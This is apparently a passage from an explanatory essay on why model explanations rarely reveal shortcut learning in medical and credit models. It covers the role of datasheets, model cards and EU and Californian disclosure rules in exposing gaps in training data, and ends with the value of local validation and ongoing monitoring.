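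Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4. The median was 3 with any of the explanations, so people became more cautious but did not reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those with TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. This supports the conclusion that explanations are much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Still, the drop from 4 to 3 suggests that explanations had some value even without a warning, especially since the median for the normal model stayed at 4 with heat maps or TCAV.

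Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. For each planted signal, they used images of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They then trained a second program on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to recognise which networks relied on the signal, and tested it on explanations from the other 60. The table shows how often the program was right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

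| Planted signal | Heat maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |

With heat maps, accuracy fell to between 59 and 69 per cent on images that had no planted signal and did not belong to the class linked to it. Most images in practice would be of this kind. The program had also learned from 140 networks whose shortcuts the researchers knew, an advantage no hospital has. The results show that the information exists, but not that anyone could extract it when nobody had thought of the shortcut.

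A heat map also shows which parts of an image a model relies on, but not what information it uses from them. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that models for detecting COVID-19 used shortcuts such as text on the X-rays and the position of the patient's shoulders. A radiologist would immediately dismiss highlighted text as irrelevant, but might think a highlighted shoulder meant that the model was using anatomical information.

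In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) compares the problem to one posed by the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", and a linguist cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers. A network trained on snowy photographs labelled "wolf" faces the same ambiguity, as does a person looking at a highlighted shoulder. Demichelis concludes that people can only have partial interpretations of such systems. That is probably true, but a partial interpretation was enough to reveal that the network relied on snow.

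Linear probing can show that a network's internal values represent a chest drain, but not whether the network uses the drain to diagnose a collapsed lung. Better evidence comes from editing the drain out of the X-ray, much as RoentMod edits conditions, and running the network again to see whether its diagnosis changes. But someone must suspect the drain before they can edit it out, so this method too is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for forming one.

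### Do readable models do better in new places?

Readable models might also generalise better, which would be a reason to prefer them even if nobody inspected them. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared a new kind of GA2M with LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees. The datasets were ordinary tables of numbers, such as house prices. A search program cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, chosen to be hard to predict from the rest. Both methods trained on the remaining data and predicted the missing region.

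The researchers measured accuracy with $R^2$, which falls below 0 when a model does worse than always predicting the average. The GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. Its average advantage was 0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49), but two datasets account for over 60 per cent of the total advantage across datasets, and the median advantage was 0.12.

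The choice of datasets also matters. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out those on which both methods had an $R^2$ below 0 in the missing region, since both had failed. On two of these, both about computer processors, LightGBM scored about −5.5 and the GA2M scored −111 and −232. Including just these two would turn the average heavily against the GA2M. Leaving out cases where neither method learned anything useful is reasonable, but a user would care how wrong a failed prediction was.

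The advantage on the other datasets probably comes from the model's smooth curves, but a smooth model can still be hard to read. This GA2M includes every pair of facts, so for the pneumonia data it would have 1,035 charts of pairs instead of ten. Caruana and colleagues had the same problem with a GA2M that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Lipton argues more generally that a linear model or decision tree can be so large that a compact neural network would be easier to follow.

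Dimitriadis and colleagues tested only gaps in the data, where the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. They did not test what happens when a shortcut stops working. The pneumonia study is more informative about that, and its readable model learned the same misleading pattern as the others.

### True to the model, the data or the world

Researchers distinguish explanations that are "true to the model", which describe what the model uses, from those that are "true to the data", which also reflect how the inputs are related in the record.

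Suppose a model receives two facts about each X-ray, whether it has a stamp and whether it shows haze. The model outputs 1 ("disease") if there is a stamp and 0 if there isn't, regardless of haze. Half the X-rays have a stamp, half show haze, and 90 per cent have both or neither. For an X-ray with both, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output. How much of that 0.5 is due to each fact?

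An explanation true to the model changes each fact separately. Changing the haze makes no difference, so the stamp gets all 0.5. An explanation true to the data asks instead how much each fact would tell someone about the output. Learning about the haze first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, and then learning about the stamp raises it to 1. If the person learns about the stamp first, it accounts for the whole increase. A common approach, based on what are called Shapley values, averages over the two orders:

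$$\text{stamp}=\frac{0.5+0.1}{2}=0.3\qquad \text{haze}=\frac{0+0.4}{2}=0.2$$

The second explanation gives the haze two fifths of the credit, although the model does not use it. Explanations of this kind make a bad model look partly sound, so someone looking for shortcuts needs the first kind. But the first kind relies on the model's output for unusual combinations, such as haze without a stamp, and the record contains few examples of these.

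Neither kind describes what would happen to the patient if somebody intervened. The asthma curve was true to both the model and the data, but wrong about what would happen if doctors sent patients with asthma home. In another example, from Lipton, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. An explanation of either model would be accurate for that model. Only someone who knows how vaccines work and which people get them can tell which explanation to believe.

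*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) argues that explainable models do not solve the underlying problem, because they too only extend patterns from past cases. A decision tree may split patients at a certain blood pressure without showing why blood pressure matters.

Habaraduwa follows the physicist David Deutsch in saying that a good explanation should be hard to vary. The myth that winter comes because of a bargain between Greek gods is easy to vary, since any other gods would explain winter just as well. General relativity can't be altered this way, and physicists used it to predict black holes before anyone had observed one. Habaraduwa thinks that such theories can reach beyond the recorded data but that inductive methods cannot.

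That last claim is too strong. The X-ray network did well in Hanoi, and a transformer trained on orbits came to represent Newton's force. One of Habaraduwa's examples suggests that the two approaches can work together. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the asteroid Ceres after only 22 observations, and Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear. Gauss fitted six numbers to the data, which is induction, but he took the form of the orbit from Kepler's laws. The more modest conclusion still holds. An explanation of a model helps people compare the model with the world only where they already know something about the world.

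### Testing instead of explaining

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation is misplaced. Grote calls their view reliabilism and attributes it to Alex London (2019) and to Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021). Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help. Reliabilists argue that medicine should judge models by the same standard and accept an unexplained model if it is reliable and benefits patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree, since they exempt thoroughly tested systems from the need for explanation.

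The view has some support, because people detected shortcuts poorly with the help of explanations. Grote also accepts that understanding how a model works is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to generalise well. A model trained on sufficiently varied data might never be given an unfamiliar case, so nobody would need to understand how it works.

Grote's main objection is to the comparison with drugs. A well-run trial supports a causal claim about a drug, and such claims carry over to new patients better than a model's accuracy does. A model can fail because a hospital buys a different camera or labels its images differently, neither of which would stop a drug from working. Grote adds that doctors need some idea of what a prediction is based on to know when to overrule it. Grote favours building parts that people can interpret into a deep network, as in a system for reading mammograms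 that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

Whether the argument from partial records applies to reliabilism depends on how people measure reliability. It applies if they measure it on held-out records, because the argument is a reason to doubt those scores. The pneumonia network was reliable by that measure. A reliabilist can answer that the proper test is a trial in which some doctors use the model to decide whom to admit and others don't. This would measure the effect of using the model, including the harm to patients with asthma, but it could detect that harm only if some of them were harmed.

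Even a trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive ordinary care, another 1,000 receive care guided by the model, and 50 in each group have asthma. The model doubles the death rate among patients with asthma, from 5 to 10 per cent, and lowers it among the others from 10 to 9.5 per cent. Expected deaths would be 97.5 with ordinary care and about 95 with the model, so on average the trial would slightly favour the model. Among the patients with asthma, expected deaths would rise from 2.5 to 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A doctor who had read the asthma rule beforehand would know to keep those patients in hospital, whatever the model predicted.

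## Disclosure of what the training data contain

Anyone using the pneumonia records could have got the same warning from a short attached note saying that doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, without having to explain a model or even train one.

Disclosure about data describes the cases a model's developers had, whereas an explanation describes the rule the model follows. People who know which patients are in a record can judge whether it covers their intended use, and their judgement applies to every model trained on it. They still can't tell which rule a particular model has learned, because more than one can fit the record. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on the same photographs but differed on pixelated images, so describing the photographs would not have helped anyone choose among the copies.

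### Datasheets and model cards

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset should have one too. They wrote more than fifty questions for its creators to answer. Several of these concern coverage:

- Is the dataset a sample from a larger set? If so, is it representative, and how did the creators check?
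- Is any information missing from individual entries, and why?
- Which subpopulations, such as age groups, does the dataset identify, and how large is each?
- Did the creators observe the data directly, get it from people's reports, or infer it from other data?
- Over what period did they collect it?
- Are there tasks for which nobody should use it?

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the answers, because writing them makes creators think about what they are doing. When they tried the questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid those about law and ethics if these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them among the other sections.

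*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a datasheet should record how the dataset's creators handled missing values and what the filled-in entries mean. Such a note would have explained the heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia records.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a companion document for models, called a model card. The card is a page or two long and covers the model's intended use, training data and test results, among other things. The paper recommends reporting results separately for different groups of people and for conditions that matter in the field. A buyer can use these separate results to estimate how the model would do on a different mix of cases.

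Suppose that a hospital is considering an X-ray model, and that the datasheet for its training data contains the following invented answers.

| Question | Answer | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| What larger set do the X-rays come from? | All chest X-rays of patients aged 16 and over at one city hospital | The data contain no infants |
| When did staff take them? | 2012 to 2018 | The data contain no cases of COVID-19 |
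| Where do the labels come from? | Software that read radiologists' reports | "Edema" means whatever that hospital's radiologists wrote |
| Which subpopulations does the dataset identify? | Staff took 12 per cent of the X-rays at the bedside | There are few examples of patients too ill to stand |

The model card reports errors on 20 per cent of bedside X-rays and 5 per cent of others. With 12 per cent at the bedside, the overall error rate on the developer's test set is 6.8 per cent. But at the hospital that wants to buy the model, half the X-rays are of adults at the bedside, 40 per cent are of other adults and 10 per cent are of infants. If the two error rates carry over, its overall error rate will be

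$$0.5\times0.20+0.4\times0.05+0.1\times e$$

where $e$ is the unknown error rate on infants. Since $e$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the result is between 12 and 22 per cent. As with the rejected loan applicants, the width of the range is the share of cases that the data leave out. The hospital can work this out only because both documents exist, and the row about labels gives it a reason to doubt that the two error rates will carry over.

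### How much developers disclose

Developers of the largest models disclose very little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information about their main general-purpose models. Five items concerned the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether it is described in enough detail for someone else to recreate it. The average score on these five was 15 per cent, and eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored zero.

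IBM disclosed all five. Without IBM, the average would have been about 8 per cent, and most of that came from companies that disclosed only the size of their data. Size indicates almost nothing about coverage. The companies did better on disclosing how they acquired their data, averaging 31 per cent.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the published scores measure those abilities.

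The average score for all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall is probably due to a harder test, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine items unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time. But some companies did stop publishing information they had published before, and only seven agreed to submit reports, down from 14 the year before.

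Smaller developers often share their models on the website Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards there, found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were much more likely to leave out the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a hospital would need most. Even a completed section may contain only a sentence or two.

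### What the law requires

The most detailed rules in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit and many of those used in medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

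The table compares the main rules as of December 2026. The last column gives a judgement of whether each rule would reveal a gap like the missing infants for the kinds of system it covers.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Applies from | Would it reveal the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, representative data | Developer and regulators | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, to them |
| EU, instructions for use | Organisations that use the system | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably |
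| EU, public summary of training content | Everyone | August 2025 | Seldom |
| EU, right to an explanation | The person affected | August 2026, but see below | No |
| California, AB 2013 | Everyone | January 2026 | Seldom |
| US, Canadian and UK principles for medical devices | Users of the device | Voluntary | Yes, if developers follow them |

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing the concern about partial records. It requires a high-risk system's data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and to take account of the place and people the system is for. Developers must also look for gaps in their data. A company that sold an X-ray model for patients of all ages would have to deal with the lack of infants in its data. If it restricted the model to adults, the same data might be representative enough.

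Regulators will receive a technical file that describes the training data, in datasheets where relevant, but the hospital will receive only the instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. These must state the intended purpose and the tested level of accuracy. They must cover performance on particular groups and relevant facts about the training data only "when appropriate", so what the hospital learns about either depends largely on how developers and regulators interpret that phrase.

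Medical devices may be subject to different rules. The amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission limit some of these requirements where the law on a type of product already gives at least equal protection.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the main sources, including large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. This helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. A reader might also notice that a whole type of source is missing, but could not tell from the summary how well the data cover a particular group of patients.

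Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a short employment history counted against them, but would not learn that the lender had no repayment records for people like them because it had always rejected such applicants. Article 86 was not postponed, but it may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define these don't apply until then.

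California's AB 2013 applies only to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, so it would not cover the X-ray model. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the law's twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection and whether the developer cleaned the data. None covers who or what the data leave out. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe their type. Had this requirement applied to the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it would have revealed the most important fact about the algorithm, that it predicted cost.

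The law requires only a "high-level summary". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that an earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, and that some developers may now claim a single collective summary is enough. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which groups the data for all the company's systems into broad categories such as public material, partner data and user data. A doctor in Hanoi would learn very little from those categories about how much Vietnamese medical text the models were trained on.

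The guidance for medical devices is more useful on this point, although it is not binding. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten principles for devices that use machine learning. Two of these are that the data should represent the intended patients, and that users should have clear information about the training and test data, the model's performance on relevant subgroups, and its known limitations. In 2024 the three regulators added guidance on how and when to give users this information.

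### Reasons for not disclosing

Companies' main objection is that their data are trade secrets. The AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in effect.

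For a medical dataset the conflict seems small. A hospital needs to know the patients' ages, the dates and who wrote the labels, and a competitor would gain little from this information. The conflict is more serious for language models, because the proportions of different languages and subjects matter to users but also reveal part of how the model was made. IBM's full marks show that a company can publish such facts and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value openness more than consumers do. Wan and colleagues suggest that a developer facing copyright lawsuits also has an incentive not to say what data it used. Such silence is understandable, but it gives users no reason to trust the model.

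A developer could instead show the details to a regulator or an auditor in confidence. This protects secrets, but a regulator can't check the data against the patients of every hospital that might buy the model.

Privacy can also prevent people from finding gaps. Checking whether a dataset under-represents an ethnic group requires knowing the ethnicity of the people in it, and Gebru and colleagues note that creators often lack this information for good reasons. Totals for the whole dataset are often enough, and reveal much less about individuals. The amended AI Act permits developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be sufficient. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

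Some datasets are too large for anyone to read, and many of those collected from the web contain no information about who wrote each document. Full datasheets take a lot of work even for small datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides them for three popular datasets and uses a much shorter format for the rest. Reviewers can still describe a dataset without reading all of it. If they classify 2,000 documents chosen at random, they can estimate the share in any one category to within about two percentage points, 95 times in 100, whether the dataset contains a million documents or a trillion. Random samples usually miss rare material, though. If one document in a million is about a particular disease, a sample of 2,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the reviewers would have to search for the disease by name.

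### Gaps that nobody has listed

The most serious objection is that people can document only the omissions they know about. Gebru and colleagues accept that creators can't foresee every use of a dataset, and say that a datasheet doesn't prove what the dataset contains. For example, nobody would list chest drains as a problem until somebody suspected that a model relied on them.

A datasheet can reveal more than its writers noticed, because it describes what they did. The people who wrote "patients aged 16 and over" may never have thought about the thymus gland, but a children's radiologist reading those words would think of it immediately. This works only if the description is specific, since "X-rays from a hospital" would not have helped the radiologist.

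The other reply is to test the model where people will use it, which is called local validation. This can reveal a failure even if nobody knows its cause. The X-ray network from NIH missed almost every case of edema at Stanford. If it had still flagged 42 per cent of them, as it did at NIH, the chance of it missing ten in a row would have been

$$0.58^{10}\approx0.004$$

Ten films with edema would therefore have been enough to show that something was wrong. Since 17 per cent of the Stanford films showed edema, radiologists would have needed to label only about 60 films to find ten. With more labelled films, they could also have chosen a better threshold.

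Local validation can't replace disclosure, because local records are partial too. If a hospital's doctors also sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, a test of the pneumonia model on its past patients would show that those with asthma seldom died, as the model predicted. A lender that tested a model on its past loans would still have no outcomes for the people it had rejected. The hospital and the lender would need to know how the outcomes in both the training data and their own records came about. Small clinics may also have nobody to label the films, or too few patients in a group to learn much about it.

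A model that passes a local test can still fail later, for instance when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, so someone has to keep checking it. Some checks need no labels. For example, if a sixth of a hospital's patients usually have edema and the model flags hardly anyone, something is probably wrong.

Other checks can miss the most important errors. If radiologists re-examine only the films a model flags, they will find its false alarms but not the cases it missed. If 2 per cent of the films it clears show disease, they would have to re-examine about 150 cleared films, chosen at random, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missed case. That is a lot of work for one error, but without it the hospital's monitoring records would have the same kind of gap as the lender's.

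The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetimes, and the 2021 principles for medical devices also recommend monitoring. Other users benefit only if someone shares the findings. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how well 13 developers of general-purpose models publicly document what happens after release. It found uneven progress and noted that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly rely on private disclosure. Gebru and colleagues' questions for documenting datasets already include whether there is an erratum, and a hospital's discovery that a model fails on infants could prompt a new entry in it.
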